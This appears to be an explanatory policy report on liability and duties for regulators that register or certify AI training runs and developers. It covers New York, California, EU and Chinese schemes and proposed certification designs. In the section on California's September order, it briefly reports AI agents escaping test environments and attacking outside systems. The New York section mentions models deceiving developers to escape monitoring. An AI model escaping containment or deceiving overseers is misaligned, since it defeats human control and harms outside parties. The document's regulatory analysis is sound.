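# Liability standards for government registries and certification of AI training runs

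## What would it mean for a registry of AI training runs to fail?

A registry of AI training runs is an official record of the large computations that produce advanced AI models. Governments have begun to register the companies that build these models and the people who audit them, and there are proposals to register or certify each run as well. The public body that operates such a scheme (the regulator) will sometimes make mistakes, such as losing a filing or certifying a model that does not qualify. Should the regulator be liable only if it failed to take reasonable care, or for any harm its mistake causes? And should the same standard apply to every kind of mistake?

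### Training runs and compute

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or substantially changes it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes a model as a large collection of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts step by step using a large amount of data. Later stages also count, including fine-tuning (further training on a narrower body of material) and reinforcement learning (training by reward). A frontier training run is one of the largest of its time, and developers expect such runs to produce their most capable models.

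The usual measure of a run's size is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in it. Most of these are floating-point operations, or FLOP. By Heim and Koessler's figures, one Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed, so a run of 10^26 operations would take 10,000 of these chips about a year. Lawmakers have used both 10^25 and 10^26 operations as compute thresholds, the amounts of training compute above which legal duties apply.

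Compute is an attractive measure because officials can know it early. A developer can estimate it from the plan for the run, and a company that rents out the chips can confirm the figure without revealing the developer's methods. By contrast, nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists or count its users before its release. Heim and Koessler add that compute tends to rise with capability, so a developer who cuts it to stay under a threshold will generally end up with a weaker model. Compute also tracks cost, they note, which keeps small firms below the threshold.

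Training compute is a crude guide to danger. Some models trained with a lot of compute pose little concern, while some small ones pose a good deal, and better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute over time. Heim and Koessler therefore want to use thresholds as a first filter to identify which models officials should examine, and to base the choice of safeguards on closer tests. They would count only the compute used in the main training run ("pre-training"), although they accept that later work on a model can add as much capability as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in compute. In contrast, a recital of the EU's AI Act includes the later stages in the count.

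The registration threshold matters for liability because it determines which training runs the regulator is responsible for recording. If a run below the threshold produces a harmful model, the regulator has not failed by leaving that run out of the registry, though the model's victims may have a grievance against the legislature for setting the threshold where it did.

### What the state asserts

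A registry is a record in which developers, models, training runs or auditors must be listed, without any official finding that they are safe. By keeping one, the state asserts that somebody made a declaration and that it is on file. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposes a fairly pure example. Developers of models above a threshold would have to tell the government, in confidence, about each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. They would keep the model itself, and registration would not necessarily impose further duties.

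Certification is a formal finding by a public body, or by a private body it recognises, that something meets a stated standard. The state or its delegate vouches for that thing, but only on the points the standard covers. For example, a certificate that a laboratory has good computer security is not evidence of whether the laboratory's model could help someone make a weapon.

A licence is permission to do something that would be unlawful without it. Hadfield and colleagues give the examples of lawyers, insurance companies and hospitals. The licensing body usually checks that applicants meet certain conditions first, so a licence normally reflects some official judgment. Depending on the conditions, that judgment may be about safety, solvency or only whether a fee was paid.

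Hadfield and colleagues would make it unlawful to deploy or use an unregistered model, and would punish deceptive or inadequate filings with at least de-registration. Registration would then work much like a licence to sell, even though nobody has examined the model. A clerical error could take a product off the market, and customers may mistake a registration number for an official endorsement.

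### Six kinds of failure

How a scheme can fail depends on what it undertakes to do. A registry that only records training runs cannot wrongly approve a model. A scheme that registers runs, certifies some of them and collects reports of problems can fail in all six ways described below. The examples are invented.

| Failure | What happens | Example | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording failure | An entry is wrong, missing or late through the regulator's own act | An official marks a valid registration as lapsed, and customers have to stop using the model | The developer |
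| Detection failure | A run that belonged in the registry escapes notice | A company spreads a run across several data centres, files nothing, and the regulator never finds out | The public, and competitors who bore the cost of registering |
| Assessment failure | A certificate or approval goes to something that did not meet the standard | The regulator certifies a model whose safeguards had failed a required test | The public, and competitors who paid to meet the standard |
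| Response failure | The regulator receives a warning and does not act on it | A report that a model is helping intruders break into computer networks lies unopened for six weeks | The public |
| Confidentiality failure | Sensitive information leaks from the regulator | Hackers copy a developer's training methods from a badly protected government server | The developer, and the public if the thief is dangerous |
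| Wrongful refusal | The regulator withholds a registration or certificate from someone entitled to it | An official misreads the rules and rejects a complete application | The developer |

In a detection, assessment or response failure, the developer or someone who misuses the model usually does the damage, and the regulator is accused of not stopping them. With a botched entry or a wrongful refusal, the regulator's own act injures the developer. A leak is an intermediate case because a thief may be involved, but the thief got the material from the regulator, which had required the developer to hand it over. Hadfield and colleagues ask for a highly secure registry for this reason.

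Causation is also difficult to prove when a registry fails to detect a training run. If registration only involves filing a form, a person harmed by an unregistered model can show that the regulator missed the run and still be unable to show that finding it would have prevented the harm. The more the regulator does with the information it collects, the easier it is to connect a registry's failures to an injury.

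### From immunity to strict liability

The law can make it very hard or very easy to win compensation from a regulator. Suppose that, in the case of the unopened report in the table, intruders use the same model in the sixth week to shut down a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the regulator.

If the regulator has immunity, the claim fails however careless the office was. Some rules instead allow liability only for bad faith or gross fault. The hospital would then have to prove, for example, that the office suppressed the report as a favour to the developer or had stopped reading reports. Under an ordinary negligence standard, the hospital would have to prove that a reasonably run office would have opened the report sooner. The regulator could reply that it received four hundred reports that month and that its staff sensibly began with those that looked most serious.

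That reply is no defense under a duty of result. If the law required the regulator to review every report within three days, a report still unreviewed on the fourth day would put it in breach, subject only to a narrow excuse, such as an event that nobody could have foreseen or withstood. Strict liability is an obligation to pay for harm without proof of fault. Under a strict rule that covered this kind of harm, the hospital would receive compensation even if officials had read the report within the hour and done everything the law required.

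### The doctor and the carrier

René Demogue, a French scholar of private law, proposed the distinction between a duty of means and a duty of result in the 1920s, when writing about contracts. A common explanation is that he wanted to reconcile two articles of the French Civil Code. The first required people looking after another's property to take the care of a *bon père de famille*, in effect a reasonable person. The second made parties who failed to perform a contract pay damages, however careful they had been, unless an outside cause had prevented performance. Demogue's distinction lets both articles stand because they suit different promises. *The Distinction between Obligations de Résultat and Obligations de Moyens*, an article in the *European Review of Private Law*, describes a duty of result as "directed at guaranteeing the attainment of a specific result" and a duty of means as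 a duty to take care.

A doctor has an obligation of means, which requires her to treat the patient to the best of her abilities. Mayer (2018) writes in *Obligations of conduct in the international law on climate change* that it would be unreasonable to hold her liable whenever she fails to cure a patient. In a written answer in the Assemblée nationale's *aléas thérapeutiques*, the French health minister traced this position to the Mercier judgment of 20 May 1936 and justified it on the ground that medicine is not an exact science. A carrier, by contrast, has an obligation of result and must bring the passenger to the destination safe and sound.

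The practical difference is who must prove what. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which hears complaints under the African Charter, explained this in a November 2009 decision concerning Cameroon. A claimant who relies on a duty of means must prove that the other side did not make the required efforts. If the duty is one of result, the claimant only has to show that the other side did not achieve the result, and the other side's only defense is to prove *force majeure*, an outside event it could neither foresee nor control.

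The UNIDROIT Principles, a model set of rules for international commercial contracts that appears in Unilex's *Selected Bibliography by Article*, define a duty of best efforts by what a reasonable person of the same kind would do in the same circumstances. According to the text in Unilex, whether a party owes this duty or a duty of result depends on, among other factors, the wording of the contract, the price, the risk normally involved in reaching the result, and the other party's power to influence performance. These rules do not bind a regulator, but they can be applied to one by analogy. Entering a complete filing correctly within five days carries little risk of failure and is within the regulator's control, whereas finding a run that a company is hiding carries a great deal of risk and depends largely on the company. The same regulator could therefore owe a duty of result for its records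 but only a duty of best efforts for its searches.

International lawyers usually speak of obligations of conduct where Demogue spoke of means. A&O Shearman's *The ICJ and the climate crisis*, a law firm's note on the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion of July 2025, reports that the court found obligations of both conduct and result in the climate treaties. A state breaks an obligation of conduct if it fails to use all means at its disposal towards the objective. The note's example of an obligation of result is adopting national policies, which a government can deliver, so a duty of result need not be a promise that no harm will occur.

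Courts do not always separate a duty to achieve a result from a duty to take care. In the Cameroon case, which arose from violence after the presidential election of October 1992, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights declared that the state had a duty to achieve a result, then held it responsible because of its "obvious lack of diligence". The Commission had already found that the authorities had warnings and acted only four days after the violence broke out. If the result alone had counted, the Commission would not have needed to find carelessness. The name a tribunal gives to a duty is therefore a weak guide to what a claimant will have to prove in the next case.

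A duty of result is also easy to confuse with strict liability, since the claimant can win under either rule without proving carelessness, but only a duty of result requires a breach. For example, a law might forbid the regulator to certify any model that fails a certain test. If a model passes, is certified and later injures someone in a way the test did not cover, the injured person has no claim under the duty of result, because the regulator complied with the law. The same person would recover under a law that required the state to compensate anyone injured by a certified model, even though the regulator did nothing unlawful.

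### Whose liability, and which remedy

None of these standards determines what the developer owes. The developer chose to train and release the model, and a victim may be able to sue it for negligence or for a defective product whatever the regulator did. Neither registration nor the regulator's immunity by itself protects the developer from liability. If the developer and the regulator both contributed to the same loss, somebody has to decide how to divide the damages between them. In practice, the regulator's liability matters most to a victim when the developer is bankrupt, abroad or impossible to identify, which may well be the case after a detection failure.

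Damages compensate a claimant for a loss that has already happened. A court may instead be able to order the regulator to act, for example by correcting an entry, deciding an overdue application, or reconsidering a refusal that rested on a mistake of law. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights (2009) made separate recommendations to Cameroon, one calling for measures to protect human rights effectively and others dealing with compensation for the victims. A rule that bars damages need not bar such orders, and a claimant seeking one usually has to show that the regulator broke the law, but not that it was careless. These orders suit some failures far better than others. A developer whose application has sat undecided for months may prefer an order setting a deadline for the decision over damages, but for the hospital in the earlier example, an order to open the report would come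 six weeks too late.

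## Which registries and certification schemes exist now?

None of the main schemes registers individual training runs. New York registers developers, and California is preparing to register the people who audit AI systems. The European Union's AI Act provides for a public list of models, while China lists services that companies offer to the public. A 2023 US federal order required developers to report planned training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

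The regulator's duties also differ greatly between laws, ranging from keeping a list of names to deciding whether an auditor is competent. The laws' liability provisions mostly concern the companies.

| Scheme | What it covers | Who must file | What the regulator must do | What the law provides on liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act (in force 1 January 2027) | Developers | Large developers of frontier models | Publish a list of those that have filed, and review developers' incident reports | State penalties for developers; no private right of action for violations |
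| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Safety policies and incidents, with no registry | Frontier developers | Run a channel for incident reports | Civil penalty for developers |
| California, AB 1405 (registry due by 1 December 2027) | Auditors | Anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law | Register auditors and publish their details | Removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General |
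| California, SB 813 (criteria due by 1 May 2027) | Auditors with official recognition of their expertise | Auditors who choose to apply | Publish criteria and decide who meets them | An audit counts as evidence in a claim for harm but does not settle it |
| European Union, AI Act | Models | Providers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations | Assess any request for an exception, and publish a list | Fines for providers |
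| China, algorithm filing | Services | Providers of services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people | Record a complete filing within 30 working days and publish it | Warnings and fines for providers |
| United States, order of 2023 (revoked) | Current and planned training | Companies training models with more than 10^26 operations | Collect the reports | No enforceable rights against the government |

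### New York's register of developers

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It defines frontier models as foundation models (general-purpose models) trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes by the developer, according to the National Law Review. Anyone who trains or starts to train such a model is a frontier developer, but only large frontier developers have to register. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

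They register with the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Its online portal was open by late November 2026. The Paypers, a payments trade publication, names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must use the portal by 1 January.

Section 1428 of the General Business Law, set out in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), requires large developers to register. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement gives the developer's business names, its main address and New York offices, and three people officials can contact. A privately held developer must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, and certain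 former owners from the past five years. For a publicly traded developer, the threshold is 50%. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes hands or the information changes materially. DIGIT publishes a list of the developers that have filed, without the contact details.

None of these items concerns a training run. A developer could file in January, start five runs above the threshold by summer and owe no new statement, as long as its names, owners, addresses and contacts stayed the same. DIGIT may be able to change this, since section 1428 lets it decide what information the statement must contain. The law firm note *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, from Davis Wright Tremaine, adds that the department can make rules "as needed" to carry out the Act. As the law stands, DIGIT would usually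 learn about a run through other documents. Developers must publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model, and large developers must also send DIGIT summaries, normally every quarter, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

New York's office therefore has less to detect than it would under a registry of runs. It has to find companies, and a company with $500 million in revenue that trains frontier models is hard to overlook. A smaller company can train an equally large model without appearing on the list, although it must still report serious incidents.

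The disclosure statement resembles a licence, but section 1428 requires no finding that the developer or its models are safe, and it states no ground for the office to reject a complete statement. If an official accidentally left a developer off the published list, the omission should not by itself make the developer's work unlawful, because the law requires the developer to have a statement on file, not to appear on the list. The developer could still lose a customer who checks the list before signing a contract.

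A developer that does not file, or does not correct false information, faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, plus any fees it owes. A full year of daily penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for a large developer. Under Section 1427 (New York State Senate, *Violations*, 2026), the Attorney General can seek separate, much higher penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These apply when a large developer fails to publish a required document or report an incident, makes certain misleading statements, or does not follow its own safety framework (its published policy for managing catastrophic risks).

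Section 1427 also provides that the Act creates no private right of action for violations. A hospital could not sue a developer merely for failing to register, though the National Law Review notes that other legal duties and remedies remain. Neither section 1427 nor section 1428 mentions claims against DIGIT itself, so those depend on New York's general law on suing public bodies. Large developers pay proportional shares of the office's direct and indirect costs, but section 1428 does not specify whether those costs would include an award of damages.

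### What DIGIT must do with incident reports

The Act gives the office further duties after a safety incident. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422* sets out a system that developers and members of the public can use to report incidents. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

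The office "shall review" reports from developers and "may review" reports from the public. In the earlier hospital example, if a developer had sent the unopened warning, the office would have had a duty to review it, although section 1422 sets no deadline. If a security researcher had sent it, section 1422 would not have required anyone to read it, and a claimant would need to find a duty elsewhere in the law.

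New York's office must take "all reasonable precautions" to keep reports about the internal use of models confidential. That is a duty of means, so a theft by skilled hackers would not by itself prove a breach of that duty. The office's duty to publish a list is closer to a duty of result, because the office fulfills it only if the list is made public. Neither provision makes the office liable for damages.

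The office may pass reports to other agencies, and it must consider sending them to the Attorney General. From 2028 it must also produce an annual report with anonymised information about the incidents it has reviewed. Incident reports are exempt from the state's freedom of information law, so an outsider who wanted to prove that the office had ignored a warning might struggle to find out whether it had received one.

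Many alarming events will not have to be reported to the office, because the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, it covers death or bodily injury resulting from loss of control of a model or from theft of or tampering with its weights (its learned parameters), as well as harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The definition also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that broke into another company's servers without injuring anyone might not qualify. It would be hard to fault the office for not acting on such an incident if nobody had to report it.

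New York's RAISE Act, as first enacted, required an independent auditor to examine each large developer's safety policies every year, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. In March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that replaced this version with one modelled on California's law, without the yearly audit. The state has since launched a research centre at Binghamton University that will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks, The Paypers reports.

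### California's register of auditors

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026. Companies and members of the public can report potential critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty from a developer that does not comply (Governor of California, 2025). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' required frameworks and transparency reports as identical. But SB 53 allows 15 days to report an incident, compared with New York's 72 hours, and has no equivalent of New York's disclosure statement.

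On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, that regulate who may assess AI systems and how. The laws were partly a response to a conflict of interest. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, pointed out in Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that independent evaluators have contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate.

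California's AB 1405 sets up a mandatory registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody in the state may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without being on it. Such an audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. According to a legal guide on Mondaq, auditors register by supplying their contact details, professional certifications, a description of their services, the laws they audit against and their standard procedures. The Government Operations Agency publishes the auditors' information.

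Registered auditors may not audit a company if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and they may not review their own earlier work. They may not assign to an audit anyone who had material responsibility for its subject at that company in the past 12 months. They must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. The agency can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General.

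An auditor must also display its registration number in its advertising, and buyers could mistake the number for an endorsement. If the agency mistakenly removed an honest auditor after 2029, the auditor could not do business in this field until someone corrected the error. The registry will also need staff. The agency estimated that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

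### Official recognition for some auditors

SB 813 adds a voluntary second tier. Auditors can apply to become "independent verification organisations", a designation the Government Operations Agency gives to those that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the agency to consider, among other things, an applicant's technical staff, methods and independence. The company being assessed may pay the organisation at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, taking into account matters such as false statements, conflicts of interest and cybersecurity lapses.

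Designation certifies the auditor, not a model or a training run. SB 813 provides that the scheme is not a state recommendation or endorsement of any AI system or model, and the agency must publish a similar notice on its website. The disclaimer does not cover the auditor, whose expertise the agency will have judged sufficient. An assessment failure in California would therefore mean designating an incompetent or compromised auditor. Someone harmed by a model would have to connect that mistake to a bad audit, the bad audit to the model's release, and the release to the injury.

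Developers do not have to hire one of these organisations to operate in California, and failing to meet a standard under SB 813 does not by itself create liability. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit conducted under a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. The Mondaq guide calls this phrase unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. On a plain reading, a jury could consider the audit alongside the other evidence and still find that the developer had been careless.

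An earlier draft would have given developers much more protection. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), private organisations chosen by the Attorney General would have certified AI models and applications. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise. This presumption would have made it harder for victims to win against the developer, giving them more reason to pursue the certifier or the public body that chose it.

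### The September order

California Governor Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September, after AI agents from leading developers had escaped test environments and attacked outside systems. The order brings forward the timetable for both laws. The agency must publish its criteria and procedures for independent verification organisations by 1 May 2027, eight months before the deadline in SB 813. It must set up the auditor registry and begin registering auditors by 1 December 2027. Secondary accounts are unreliable on the registry deadline, and the Mondaq guide gives both May and December.

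The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the state, its agencies or its employees. An auditor that had prepared for a May opening could not sue under the order if the agency was late. This limit applies only to the order, and the duties in the two statutes do not depend on the order.

Newsom also asked for recommendations by 16 November on four possible changes to the law: placing verification organisations inside the largest developers' laboratories, having them check the documents that developers must file, requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, and widening the definition of a reportable incident. The last change would address a gap like the one in New York's law. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes SB 53's bar for reportable incidents as high, and the governor wanted the definition to cover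 a range of cases in which developers lose control of a model.

### The recommendations of November 2026

The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, would take California much closer to certifying training runs. The state would set baseline standards, and independent organisations would test and verify compliance "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment", according to the governor's announcement in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). One of the report's four outside expert advisers was Gillian Hadfield, who joined others in 2023 in calling for a national registry for large models.

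Verification organisations would need a licence, which the state could revoke if they lost their independence or technical competence. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu Agency report, they would turn the state's standards into tests, conduct ongoing assessments and give regulators their unredacted findings. A regulator that received these findings could no longer claim ignorance of the problems described in them. A New York official who knows only a developer's address and owners could be held responsible for much less.

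According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the report also suggests that state officials might assign auditors to developers. Rif Saurous of the auditing nonprofit METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories to get more work. Having the state assign auditors would reduce that pressure, but it would also involve officials in each assessment, and a victim could then blame them for assigning an unsuitable auditor.

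Another proposal would let officials order an immediate halt to a model when there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect before court review, though the developer could ask for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and withdraw the order once the danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would investigate after each order. These limits offer some protection against mistakes. A mistaken order could still cost a developer a great deal of money in the days before a judge lifted it, but it could be worse for the public if officials hesitated to act.

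Two of the other recommendations would give regulators earlier information by requiring developers to report a critical incident within 48 hours instead of 15 days and to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

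Illinois's law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027. Its requirements are similar to those of SB 53, but The Paypers reports that it also requires independent audits of safety compliance. The largest developers will therefore face both mandatory registration in New York and mandatory audits in Illinois, while California's audit scheme remains voluntary.

### The European Union and China

The EU's AI Act comes closest to registering training runs, although it requires companies to report models, not runs. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to have capabilities high enough to pose systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. Article 52 requires the provider, the company that places the model on the market, to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The notice can therefore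 be due before the training run ends.

The provider can argue in its notice that the model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risks. The Commission must assess that argument, and it can also classify a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative. It must publish an up-to-date list of these models while protecting trade secrets. The Commission therefore has a judgment to make that DIGIT does not. If it wrongly accepted a provider's argument, the provider of a dangerous model would avoid the stricter duties, which include testing the model, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and maintaining good cybersecurity.

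Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the provider to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider that has notified the Commission can continue training without waiting for approval. The Act uses private certifiers, called notified bodies, for some high-risk AI systems, but they do not certify training runs.

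China's filing system covers services offered to the public. Rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, apply to providers whose services can influence public opinion or mobilise people. These providers must file their name, the type of service and algorithm, and a self-assessment, among other items, within ten working days of starting the service. The Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, extend this duty to generative services of the same kind and also require a security assessment. A company that trains a model only for its own researchers would not have to file under these provisions, whatever the size of the training run.

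The Chinese rules are unusually exact about what officials must do. The cyberspace authority must record a complete filing within 30 working days, issue a number and publish the entry. If the filing is incomplete, the authority must give the provider its reasons within the same period. Meeting that deadline is a duty of result. New York's duty to review incident reports has no comparable time limit.

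### The federal order that covered training runs

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, came closer to a registry of training runs than any current law. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to report current and planned training to the federal government, along with their security measures, who held the model's weights, and the results of safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to collect this information every quarter, including plans for the next six months, but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

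The reports were to go to the government in confidence, and the order did not provide for a public list or official approval of each run. The government's main risks were therefore leaks and failure to act on warnings. Like Newsom's order, this one disclaimed creating any enforceable rights against the government.

No compulsory federal scheme has replaced it. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a company that ignores it breaks no law. President Trump has separately ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine regards the New York and California laws as prime targets.

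## How could a scheme for training runs be designed?

Proposed schemes for training runs follow two main designs. A registry collects basic facts about a model, usually just before its release. A certification scheme involves officials much earlier, because they approve the training plan, monitor the run and judge the finished model. Certification gives the regulator more chances to prevent harm, but it also requires more decisions that could be wrong.

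### Registration before release

In 2023, Hadfield and colleagues proposed a registry that would start with models slightly more capable than GPT-4, which was OpenAI's best model at the time. They suggested that a secure office in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run it. Developers would describe their training data to the office but would not hand over the data files.

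Hadfield later helped to write a more detailed version. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, give example thresholds under which a developer would have to register a model that meets any one of these conditions:

- at least 10^26 operations of training compute;
- at least 10^14 tokens of training data (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word);
- at least 10^12 active parameters, meaning those the model uses to process each token, since many large models use only some of their parameters at a time;
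- at least 10^23 operations, if the model trained mainly on data from a high-risk field, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or has shown that it makes dangerous work in that field easier.

The developer would file the model's size, training compute and data sources, and a general description of its design, hardware and security. It would also report the results of any safety tests it had run and explain how it monitors the model after release. The registry would not require particular tests or set a pass mark, because McKernon and colleagues considered the available tests too immature.

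The developer would have to file before members of the public got access to the model, and confirm or update the filing twice a year. Related models could share an entry as a "family". A new version would generally need a full filing only if it exceeded the family's previous maximum by 20% in size, compute or training data, or did much better on a test of dangerous capabilities. For example, if the family's largest run so far had used 1.1 × 10^26 operations, then other things being equal, the developer would only have to report the name of a version trained with 1.3 × 10^26, but a version trained with 1.4 × 10^26 would need a full filing.

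Only approved officials could see most of the registry. Everyone else could use a public search page to check whether a developer had registered a particular model.

### Enforcement through customers

Both registry proposals rely on developers' customers to enforce the rules. Suppose a bank wants to use a new model to answer its customers' questions. Under McKernon and colleagues' design, the bank would look up the model's identifier on the public page or ask the developer for a digital certificate. The bank could be fined for using a model that should have been registered but was not. Other businesses would have the same reason to avoid the model, so the developer would lose sales.

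McKernon and colleagues would also fine developers directly, either a daily sum or a percentage of annual turnover. They put more weight on the ban because it needs fewer public officials. They point out that banks already have to check their customers' identities, and that US employers have to check that new staff may legally work.

Customers cannot easily work out how much compute went into a model, so they would usually have to take the developer's word that it fell below the thresholds. McKernon and colleagues expect business contracts to include guarantees of this, and they see little value in prosecuting members of the public who use an unregistered chatbot. The ban also puts little pressure on a developer that keeps a model for its own staff, because there is no customer to check. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with a copy can run the model, and officials cannot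 shut it down by closing a single website.

Developers could display a symbol showing that they had registered. McKernon and colleagues at one point call it a "stamp of approval", but registration would not mean that anyone had approved the model.

### The five phases of certification

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a much more demanding scheme, adapted from the process by which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration would follow each large model from the first plans to public use. The developer would need the agency's approval to move from one phase to the next.

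The first phase, Ideation, ends with a report of how much compute the developer plans to use. The regulator decides whether the project needs certification. The normal threshold is 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning, but officials could require certification for a smaller run if the model had an unusual design.

In the second phase, Before Training, the developer applies for permission to train. It describes the model and its data in full, gives a timetable with the number of operations, and names the data centres. It also predicts how well the model will perform at several points during training, called checkpoints, and sets out safety measures to match. A board of officials and independent experts decides whether the predictions are reasonable and the safety measures adequate. If so, the regulator grants a training authorisation specifying the approved compute, timetable and sites.

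During the third phase, Training, officials inspect the sites and compare the model's results at each checkpoint with the predictions. If the results are well ahead of the predictions, the developer must revise its forecast and may have to improve security. The board can pause the run in extreme cases, for example if the model matches the best model in the world a third of the way through training and is still improving fast.

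Meanwhile, the regulator takes the lead in writing the "certification basis", a list of all the requirements the model must meet before release, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one. At the end of the phase, the regulator must decide whether a model that met every requirement would be ready for release, and whether the planned experiments could show that the model had met them.

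The fourth phase is Compliance Showing and Finding. The developer runs the experiments, and officials with full access to the model repeat a sample of them, preferably without telling the developer which ones. The board then decides whether the model meets each requirement and whether it is safe enough overall. Approval comes with a "model deployment card" stating where and how the developer may use the model, and any other use is illegal. If a model fails, the board might still approve it for a narrower use, such as work by trusted employees.

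The final phase, Post-Deployment, has no approval document of its own. The regulator inspects the developer, collects incident reports and helps repeat the tests as people find new ways to use the model. The certificate does not need regular renewal, but the regulator can suspend or revoke it, and can also fine the developer.

The certification basis may be the hardest of these decisions to get right. If the list omits a danger, officials can check every item perfectly and still certify a harmful model. *Certified Safe* rates this problem as "deep", its most serious grade. Aviation regulators have decades of accidents to learn from, and the FAA can require a commercial space launch to keep the expected number of casualties from certain hazards below 0.0001. Nobody can yet calculate such a figure for a frontier model. A court could much more easily decide whether a model passed the listed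 tests than whether the list was complete.

### Designs that expand in stages

A government could start with notification and add approvals later. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes a path in which companies first tell the government about planned frontier runs. They might then have to submit a "safety case", a structured argument that a run is acceptably safe, of the kind that nuclear power plants already need. Eventually, companies could need regulators' approval before training and again before release.

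Belfield would use access to chips as an incentive. A company that rejected oversight would not be allowed to accumulate the many advanced chips that a frontier run needs. Unlike a ban on customers, this could work even before the company had a product to sell. It would also make a wrongful refusal more harmful, since a developer that lost access to chips by mistake might be unable to train at all.

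In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a federal blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. It would apply to developers that have trained or begun to train a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Developers would file their safety frameworks with a regulator instead of registering individual runs. The regulator would publish the frameworks and hold them to federal minimum standards. Government examiners would test the models and check whether each company followed its framework.

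Developers would also report confidentially every quarter on how far AI systems were automating their research, and would have to report a major change within four business days. ARI would penalise knowingly false statements but protect a developer that corrected its own errors in good faith. Passing an examination would not give the developer immunity from claims. The blueprint does not discuss claims against the government for a careless examination.

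Under ARI's plan, senior federal officials could halt training, internal use or release in an emergency. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. By contrast, ARI says, the Trump administration now regularly prevents releases on criteria it has not specified. A developer that did not know the criteria would struggle to prove that a refusal was wrongful.

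### Calculating the compute

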